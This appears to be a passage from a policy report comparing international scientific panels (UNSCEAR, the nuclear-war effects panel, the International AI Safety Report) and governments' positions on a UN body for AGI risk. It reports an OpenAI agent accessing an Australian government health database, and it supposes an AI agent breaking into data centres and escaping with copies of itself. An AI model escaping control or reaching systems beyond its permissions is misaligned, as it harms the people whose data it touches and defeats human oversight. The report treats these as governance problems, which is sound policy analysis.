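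Fallout crosses borders, so a laboratory in any country could measure radioactive strontium in soil, milk or human bone. The committee collected these measurements from governments and estimated the harm to health, which its scientists could do without knowing how the bombs worked. Its reports of 1958 and 1962 gave diplomats a common set of figures, and in 1963 the three countries agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. The reports probably helped, though public protest and the Cuban missile crisis also pushed governments towards the ban.

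The committee could not find out what a government kept secret within its own borders. In September 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant near Kyshtym in the Urals, and the authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people away. Soviet scientists sat on the committee throughout, but its 1958 and 1962 reports did not cover the accident, which the Soviet government did not acknowledge until 1989.

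Outsiders can measure what a released AI model does, just as they could measure nuclear fallout. But if a company uses a model only internally, a panel of eminent scientists would be no better at finding a dangerous ability in it than UNSCEAR was at finding the Kyshtym nuclear accident, which the Soviet Union kept secret.

UNSCEAR still exists and has 31 member countries. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) write that governments supply data and review drafts but do not approve them. They thought this light involvement would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and UNSCEAR avoids economic benefits and safety standards. UNSCEAR is also slow, and did not publish its full assessment of the March 2011 Fukushima accident until April 2014. The UN Scientific Panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in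 shows that a UN body can explain an accident much faster.

### The panel on the effects of nuclear war

The General Assembly set up another independent panel, on the effects of nuclear war, eight months before the one on AI. The Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) requires 21 volunteers to examine what a nuclear war would do to the climate, health, farming, ecosystems and economies, from the first days to decades later. The Secretary-General appoints them without a vote in the Assembly. They may commission new studies, including computer models, whereas the AI panel may only review existing research.

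In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 144 states voted for the panel on 1 November 2024. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it, and the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea abstained. China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote in favour. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that had campaigned for the panel, reported in *New UN panel will study the effects of nuclear war* (2024) that France and the United Kingdom lobbied other NATO members to vote no, without success.

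Britain's ambassador, David Riley, explained his government's position by arguing that the panel's aims were vague and that it could produce no "new" evidence, because the world already knew that nuclear war would be devastating (Riley, in *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*). He also hoped that voluntary contributions would meet the cost.

The argument about evidence is weak because the panel can commission modelling and scientists disagree about important details. In 2018, for example, researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calculated that a war between India and Pakistan would put far less soot into the upper atmosphere than earlier studies had found, and so would cool the climate much less. Izumi Nakamitsu (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, adds in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel* that the last UN study, from the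 1980s, did not consider how damage would spread through today's interconnected economy.

The panel first met in September 2025 and chose Ana María Cetto, a Mexican physicist, as its chair. Cetto (2025), in *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*, told governments that members had formed three working groups: one on physical effects, one on direct harm to people and ecosystems, and one on economic and social consequences. The groups meet every two or three weeks. One member serves as scientific secretary and looks for gaps and inconsistencies between the groups' work. The AI panel's seven groups could use someone in that role too.

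Panel members took part in a consultation at UN headquarters on 30 April 2026, where campaigners asked for regular contact with outside experts, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II*. *Session Program* (2026), a timetable from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), listed another session in Geneva in September. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) mentions that the work was still under way in November. The Assembly will consider the final report in 2027, so it is too early to judge whether the panel has changed any government's mind.

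War plans are even more secret than AI models, but the UN panel assessing the impact of nuclear war can do most of its work without them. Its members can assume that a certain number of warheads explode over certain cities and calculate the results. At least one member, Manvendra Dubey, works at Los Alamos, according to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*. He can contribute his knowledge of atmospheric science without revealing anything classified.

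An AGI panel could work from scenarios in the same way. It might assume that an AI agent able to break into data centres has escaped with a thousand chips' worth of computing power, and ask how long companies would take to find every copy. The answer would help governments prepare even if no company admitted to having such an agent. But physicists can calculate the blast from a given warhead much more reliably than anyone can predict what an escaped agent would do, so the panel would have to give wide ranges for its estimates.

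### The International AI Safety Report

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments commissioned a report on the risks of advanced AI, chaired by Bengio. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition on 29 January 2025, and a second edition in February 2026. According to *International AI Safety Report*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, 96 experts worked on the first full edition.

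The report covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and how well anyone can measure or reduce those risks. It leaves out narrower systems such as facial recognition and says little about benefits. This focus makes it the closest thing to a regular scientific assessment of AGI, at least under the AGI expert panel's looser definition.

Independent researchers write the text with help from a secretariat at Britain's AI Security Institute. Representatives of about 30 countries, the European Union and the UN comment on drafts, but Bengio has the final say over the wording. A government that dislikes a passage can publish its disagreement. According to Pouget and colleagues, Ireland's representative did so in 2024, objecting that the interim report's general tone was "excessively negative". In the climate panel, the same objection could have delayed the summary for days.

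The arrangement depends heavily on one chair and one host government. Britain alone set the rules, and most of the countries that took part were rich. The writers also could not use confidential company data, so they had no better view of unreleased models than the UN Scientific Panel has.

Even so, they were more informative about AGI than the UN panel was in July 2026. The first edition said that AI might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. It also reported that some experts find loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others consider it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Governments could read this seventeen months before the UN panel's first report, which did not mention experts who doubt that loss of control will happen.

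A yearly report was still too slow. The first edition covered evidence only up to early December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced much better test results with a new model, o3. Bengio, the chair, had to add a note before publication. His team issued a short "Key Update" on new capabilities in October 2025 and another on safeguards in November. Short updates suit fast-changing figures, and readers can consult the long edition for the rest.

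### How the two AI assessments divide the work

The Safety Report and the UN Scientific Panel do not appear to have published any agreement on how to divide topics between them. In practice, the Safety Report examines the risks of general-purpose AI in depth, while the UN panel covers all non-military AI. Both cover AI capabilities, cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

Bengio has much more power over the Safety Report than over the UN panel, where he shares the chair and needs broad agreement from 40 members. Having him in both places saves effort because he knows what each group has already read. Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded, says several members of its community also contributed to the UN panel's July report.

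The disadvantage is that the two assessments are less independent than they look. A warning that appears in both should count as somewhat more than one opinion but less than two. Governments that think Bengio worries too much about loss of control can discount both reports for that reason. Choosing a different chair for the next Safety Report would fix much of this and have few drawbacks.

### The proposal for two parallel assessments

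In a Carnegie proposal of August 2024, Pouget and colleagues suggested dividing the work between the UN and a separate body. They argued that no single institution could include every country, work quickly and keep high scientific standards at the same time. The proposal came out of a workshop with Oxford scholars, and its 24 authors include Renan Araujo, who later joined the AGI expert panel.

| What they proposed or expected | What has happened |
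|---|---|
| Governments help write the UN report, as in the climate panel | Governments appoint the UN panel's members but do not approve its text |
| The UN takes several years over each report | The UN panel published its first report within four months of its first meeting |
| A UN report written by scientists alone might say too little about risk | Partly true of the July 2026 report, but not of the brief on loss of control |
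| A separate yearly report on advanced AI continues | It has, with a second edition in February 2026 |
| That report moves to a permanent international host | It has not moved |
| A formal agreement links the two | None is public, though Bengio leads both |

The paper was right that advanced AI needed its own report, but it overestimated how slow the UN would be, perhaps because it assumed the UN would copy the climate panel. As a result, there are now two reports by scientists and none that governments have helped to write. The lack of such a report matters little until governments start to negotiate an AGI treaty.

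The search for a host has been the least successful part of the plan. The candidates were the network of government AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, an association of scientific organisations. The network was rated the best protected from political disputes, but its members have since dropped "safety" from its name. The OECD has the staff, but China is not a member. The report has stayed with Britain, where one budget cut could end it, but this has at least kept China involved, since the Beijing researcher Zeng Yi represented his country on the first advisory panel.

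### What an AGI panel could borrow

| Body | Who chooses the experts | Who sets the questions | How often it reports | What governments can do to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone technology panel | Treaty parties, for the main panel | Treaty parties | Every year, with larger periodic assessments | Nothing; they decide how to act on it |
| UNSCEAR | Member governments | The committee and the Assembly | Every few years on major subjects | Comment on drafts |
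| Nuclear war panel | The Secretary-General | The Assembly, in the founding resolution | Once, in 2027 | Nothing |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and secretariat choose the writers | Governments set the subject, the chair the details | Every year, with updates between editions | Comment and publish dissent |

An AGI panel should include people from industry, but mostly on specialist committees, and they should declare their interests publicly. It should also recruit from outside the companies that build frontier models, such as engineers at cybersecurity firms, cloud providers and banks. These engineers understand the technology well and would suffer from an uncontrolled AI agent, so they have the same kind of reason to contradict AI developers that SC Johnson had to contradict other makers of spray cans.

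Secrecy limits a panel less than one might expect, because its members can test released models, as scientists once measured fallout, and use scenarios to consider undisclosed systems. Pouget and colleagues also suggest that companies could give confidential data to a trusted intermediary, which would combine and anonymise it before passing it on. A government testing institute could do this job. But finding a hidden accident like Kyshtym would still take reporting laws, inspectors or a whistleblower.

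Requests from governments are most useful when a decision depends on the answer. Parties to the ozone treaty ask whether farmers can do without a particular pesticide because they must vote on it that year. Until an AGI treaty gives governments such votes, the Global Dialogue could send the UN Scientific Panel two or three questions a year. A specific question, such as whether developers can shut down every running copy of an agent within an hour, would produce a more useful reply than a general one about the risks of AGI. The Assembly could also let the panel make technical recommendations when governments ask for them. The ozone panel does this while staying out of policy, and its members have kept the confidence of both companies and governments for more than thirty years.

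How quickly a panel can publish depends on its staff as well as its procedures. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed out to UN negotiators in 2025 that most independent scientific panels work in fields where the science moves slowly. The volunteers on the nuclear war panel can take until 2027 because the physics of warheads will not change before then. Bengio's team has produced both long reports and shorter updates, partly because the British institute gave it full-time staff who understand frontier models. The UN Scientific Panel borrows its secretariat. Ten or fifteen technical staff who answered to the panel's members would probably improve its coverage of AGI more than another forty eminent volunteers would.

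## Which governments would support a UN body on AGI

Any UN body on AGI would need governments to vote for it, ratify its treaty or give it information. No government appears to have taken an official position on the AGI expert panel's proposals. The evidence of what governments would accept is therefore indirect, and comes from their statements about AI in general and their votes on the UN Scientific Panel.

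### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

France held the presidency of the Security Council in September 2026 and called a meeting on the risks of frontier AI for the 23rd. It argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The Center on International Cooperation notes that on the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

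Yoshua Bengio addressed the Council along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. He described a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said "we could lose control of the future to AI". ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei and Altman both asked governments to set safeguards and prevent any one company or country from gaining too much power.

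Amodei made the most specific requests. He wanted governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and handling loss of control. None of this requires a UN agency, and AI companies could adopt much of it themselves. Still, a government that opposes international rules now has to explain why it is less worried than the people who build the technology.

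Governments at the Council briefing drew opposite conclusions from the same warnings. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the company heads that the world could not leave it to them to prevent a disaster. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control did not justify a pause or a new global structure. The Council hears speakers at briefings but does not vote.

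### Why the United States refuses

American opposition is recent. The United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI in March 2024, under President Biden, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it.

Kratsios has repeatedly stated the Trump administration's opposition to global governance of AI. In September 2025 he told the Security Council that the administration rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In New Delhi in February 2026 he argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to New India Abroad's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*. At the Council in September 2026 he warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This statement is slightly milder because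 it accepts that governments will discuss AI at the UN.

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives some of the reasons. According to the plan, many international efforts favour "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas that conflict with American values, and the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the administration's preferred alternative, which is to make American practice the global standard without a treaty by selling other countries American chips, models and software as a package.

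China belongs to every universal UN body and helps choose its leaders, so the worry about Chinese influence has some basis. But China would have more influence over a body without the United States, so this is a poor reason for the United States to stay out. The objection to regulation is harder to answer, because it applies to any body that could inspect or delay American companies, whoever ran it.

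That leaves some room for a weak body. The administration has agreed to exchange information about AI incidents with China, and an American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, said in February 2026 that it would work with "like-minded nations" on AI. It seems to object much more to outside authority over American companies than to discussing risks. It might tolerate an observatory that received only the information governments chose to send, but it would almost certainly reject a UN certifier.

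### China and Russia

China wants the UN to have a central role in AI governance. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to give equal weight to development and safety, according to the state news agency Xinhua (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). ABC News reports that Fu also wanted every country to be free to choose its AI technology. He warned against a "clique" that forces others to take sides, accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony", and promoted open-source models, which are China's speciality.

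These complaints apply to the American limits on chip exports to China. At the UN, China can make them to an audience of mostly developing countries, many of which also want cheaper access to AI. This approach worked in July 2024, when the General Assembly, with American support, adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity.

A government can support the UN as a forum without accepting UN inspectors. President Xi Jinping told his hosts in Washington in September 2026 that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). But China does not appear to have said that it would let an international body into its laboratories, and its emphasis on each country's freedom to choose suggests that it would resist. China would most likely support a forum, as well as training and technology for developing countries, but negotiate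 at length over anything stronger.

Russia is more explicit about the limits. Its deputy ambassador told the Council that people must keep control of AI, but that each state should choose its own controls. He also wanted any international dialogue to be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. A consensus rule would let any country, including Russia, block a decision. At the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, Russia also stressed national legal frameworks, open-source models and access to AI without discrimination, according to an attendee's notes in the G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 2*.

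Russia's stated reason is that AI should not be the monopoly of a few chosen states or companies, according to Алешин (2026) in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, a report for the Russian broadcaster Vesti. Russia would also gain from a right of access, because it has no leading AI developer and faces Western restrictions on buying chips. National licences for AGI would suit its position, but having a UN agency certify them would not.

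### The European Union and Britain

The European Union is the most plausible supporter of a body with real powers, because its companies are already subject to binding rules. The EU's AI Act also applies to foreign developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe. An international standard close to the EU's would impose similar duties on competitors the Act doesn't cover.

When the General Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel in August 2025, Denmark's representative, speaking for the EU, welcomed the consensus as a sign that the UN could still deal with fast-changing technology, according to the UN's *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The EU's priorities were the panel's scientific independence and a Global Dialogue open to more than governments. A year later, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, went further at the Security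 Council, saying that AI capabilities must not outpace people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, and urging states to write common rules within the UN.

Britain has moved in the same direction. According to the UN record of the Council's AI debate in September 2025, Deputy Prime Minister David Lammy said that the only way forward was "resilience", a policy of coping with AI more than controlling it. In September 2026 Miliband promised to make the control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. One advantage of the G20 is that the United States, China, Russia and the EU are all members. But it works by consensus, so an American refusal would be as much of a problem there as at the UN.

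### The Group of 77

The Group of 77 and China has 134 members, more than two-thirds of the UN, so no proposal can pass the General Assembly if the group votes against it. In August 2025 Iraq's delegate, speaking for the group, asked for a framework that gives everyone access to AI and stops the gap between rich and poor countries from widening. He stressed sovereignty, equity and transparency, and called for "full inclusion of developing countries" in decisions about AI.

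According to the United Nations transcript, a speaker at the first Global Dialogue explained these demands by noting that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy and that Africa attracted only 3% of the world's data-centre investment in 2024. The speaker also warned that making national rules compatible must not mean making them uniform. A government without an AI strategy or much data-centre investment has more urgent needs than certifying an AGI that it will not build.

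These governments also care about loss of control. At the Security Council, Liberia's ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, said hesitation now must not become "tomorrow's catastrophe". An uncontrolled AI agent would harm poorer countries as well as rich ones, and poorer countries would have fewer engineers to deal with it. The group would probably support an AGI body that came with money for training, testing and computing power, but without that money the proposal would depend on the group's goodwill.

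### Three decisions in the General Assembly

Governments have made three formal decisions about the UN's new AI bodies, and each tells something different about their support.

| Date | What governments decided | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | To create the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | No vote | No vote | No vote |
| February 2026 | To appoint the panel's 40 members | 117 | 2 | 2 |
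| November 2026 | To approve, in committee, a Russian draft on AI governance | 79 | 57 | 47 |

In August 2025 the United States did not ask for a vote on resolution 79/325, which created a panel on AI, although at the same meeting it demanded one on a routine text about cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It was the only country to vote against that text. Washington may have let the AI resolution through because the panel had so little power.

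Six months later the administration had changed its mind. Lovelace called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and complained that the UN had chosen the panel's members in a "nontransparent" way. According to Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, she also said the United States would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

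The February vote is good evidence that the United States cannot stop the Assembly from creating a modest body. It is weaker evidence of enthusiasm, because 72 of the 193 member states did not take part and the governments that supported the proposal did not have to pay, report or open a laboratory.

### The Russian draft

The third decision, a vote in late November 2026 on a Russian draft about AI, split supporters of the UN Scientific Panel. The vote took place in the Second Committee, where all member states discuss economic and financial questions before the General Assembly takes them up. The draft supports the panel and the Global Dialogue, and affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development. One of its 13 points calls for the protection of human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reports in *Зампостпреда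 при ООН* (2026) that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft.

Reports differ on the number of abstentions. The Russian newspaper gives 42, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN press release, gives 47. The higher figure is more likely to be right because it brings the number of countries taking part to 183, in line with the 183 and 184 that voted on two other texts the committee approved the same day, on sandstorms and on trade.

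The EU opposed the draft, which supports the panel, even though it had backed the panel from the start. Ireland's representative, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had held substantive discussions there. That process is probably the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural, and Britain said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

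Russia denied that its text created duplicate processes. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western states of using tricks to delay important decisions. He said the text's supporters wanted to build their digital future without "diktat" from certain states and corporations. Russia had told the Security Council two months earlier that dialogue on AI must rest on consensus, but it pushed this text through even though 57 countries opposed it.

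Developing countries also split their votes. Cuba supported the draft because it wanted developing countries to help write the rules. Zambia, which belongs to the "Friends of AI" group with Russia, abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue. Paraguay voted against. Russia, Belarus and Mexico supported the draft but do not belong to the Group of 77, so at most 76 of the group's 134 members voted for it.

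The vote is therefore a poor guide to which governments would support a UN body on AGI. Many of the 57 opponents had approved the panel's members in February, and some of the 79 supporters would resist any body that could inspect them. The vote does show how easily a dispute over who proposes a text, and when, can divide countries that agree on much of its content. Supporters of an AGI body would benefit from having sponsors from both Europe and the developing world, much as the Assembly chose Spain and Costa Rica to lead the talks on the panel.

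The vote count matters for any body that would need UN money. Abstentions do not count, so the committee cast 136 votes (79 + 57).

- Share in favour: 79 ÷ 136 = 58%
- Needed for a simple majority: 69 votes
- Needed for two-thirds: 91 votes

The draft passed easily because it needed only a simple majority. The Assembly requires a two-thirds majority for budgetary questions, and the same coalition would have been 12 votes short of that. To reach two-thirds, Russia would have had to win over 12 opponents or persuade 35 of the 47 abstaining countries to vote in favour (114 to 57).

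A coalition of this kind could still create an observatory and ask for donations, but the likely donors include Japan, Norway, Switzerland and the EU's members, which were on the other side. The February coalition would not have this problem, because it won by 117 votes to 2, far above two-thirds, and included most of the countries that could pay.

The full Assembly was due to consider the Russian draft in December but does not appear to have voted by 5 December. The same 193 states can vote in both the committee and the full Assembly, so a result very different from the committee's would be surprising.

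### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have meanwhile started to deal with AI incidents bilaterally. Their economic officials discussed early warnings at meetings in New York before Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. At the summit, the two presidents agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents.

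The United States and China used different names for their dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council's announcement of an "AI Dialogue". President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the two names probably mean the same thing. In a treaty, such a difference could leave the parties with different ideas of which systems they had promised to report.

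On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, set out his expectations for the next round of US-China talks, planned for a summit in Shenzhen the following week. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". Bessent also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

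A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a threshold for alerts, each government can decide that an embarrassing incident is not serious enough to report. Each government can also only report what its companies tell it.

Even so, the channel could do more for early warning than anything the UN has created, because it links the two countries where most of the leading AI companies are based. It also shows that an administration hostile to global governance will accept a narrow duty to warn when the other side does too.

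The channel gives other countries nothing directly. If an American agent enters an Australian database, Australia gets no right to a warning from it. Nuclear history suggests how a UN body could fill this gap. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about accidents that risked setting off a nuclear weapon. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986, states took only five months to adopt a convention on early notification. Both superpowers joined the convention, which requires a country to inform the IAEA and any states that may be affected when a nuclear accident could spread radiation across borders.

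A similar convention for AI would cover much less than the AGI expert panel wanted, with no licences, red lines or joint laboratories. But the United States and China would only have to extend to other countries a promise they have already made to each other, which is much easier to defend in Washington than a new regulator. The main difficulty is detection. Radiation monitors in Sweden revealed the Chernobyl accident before Moscow announced it, but a foreign government may never notice an AI agent in its systems.

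### The Bridgetown summit

At the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados in November 2026, António Guterres called for a global framework to manage the risks of AI, with independent oversight and a voice for the countries exposed to those risks, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

Guterres's practical requests were more modest than this suggests. He wanted countries to test AI in comparable ways, use the same terms and learn from each other's serious incidents, while allowing national approaches to differ. He also wanted more countries to be able to test whether AI systems work safely in local conditions. A UN-supported network for this kind of training has 27 centres in five regions, and he has proposed a global fund to add to it. The UN Scientific Panel had published a brief on the same subject the day before.

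This programme could attract European governments by offering comparable safety tests, and developing countries by offering money and skills. Russia could accept the part about national approaches. The United States might not object to common terms and tests as long as no UN body could act on the results. The programme is therefore a more promising start than an agency, though it would do little about a dangerous model inside an American or Chinese company.

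### Working without the United States

Without the country that has most of the leading developers, a UN body could still review research, as the UN Scientific Panel does, but it could monitor, certify or inspect very little.

Treaties without the most powerful states have a mixed record. About 160 countries belong to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but the treaty still did a lot of good because many countries that had used or made mines gave them up. The treaty banning nuclear weapons took effect in January 2021 without any nuclear-armed states and has not eliminated any warheads. An AGI treaty without the United States and China would be much more like the nuclear ban, because the companies whose behaviour must change are in so few countries.

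Other governments have some influence over American developers through their markets. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in Europe to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. If the EU changed its confidentiality rules, the office could pass a summary of these reports to a UN observatory without asking the US government. The reports would still leave an important gap, because the requirement probably does not cover a research model that a company uses only in its American offices.

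Companies could also cooperate directly, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did when they signed the Paris declaration on testing in November. Their support is useful, but a company can withdraw it when a competitor gains ground, and the US government could press its companies not to share information with a UN body it opposes.

### The next Secretary-General and the new Congress

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. His successor can set up an expert group without a vote, as Guterres did with the Advisory Body in 2023, and could ask it to study an AGI agency. Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General can also alert the Security Council to a threat to international peace. If the Assembly keeps the UN Scientific Panel beyond early 2029, the new Secretary-General will propose its next 40 members.

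The Secretary-General cannot use any of these powers to make the United States or China consent. Both countries can veto candidates for the job, so a determined campaigner for international control is unlikely to be chosen. A successor who is good at finding compromises may achieve more than one who cares deeply about AGI, since the November vote showed how badly the UN's members needed a compromise.

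The new US Congress, which Democrats will control from January 2027, could have more influence, but mainly through domestic law. It could require developers to report dangerous abilities and incidents to the American government, which would then have reliable information to share through the channel with China. President Trump could veto such a law, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

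Congress cannot make the president join a UN body or sign a treaty. If he did sign a treaty, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it before he could ratify it, so Democrats would need Republican votes. Unless an accident changes Trump's mind, the earliest realistic date for full American membership of a strong AGI agency is January 2029, when the next president takes office.
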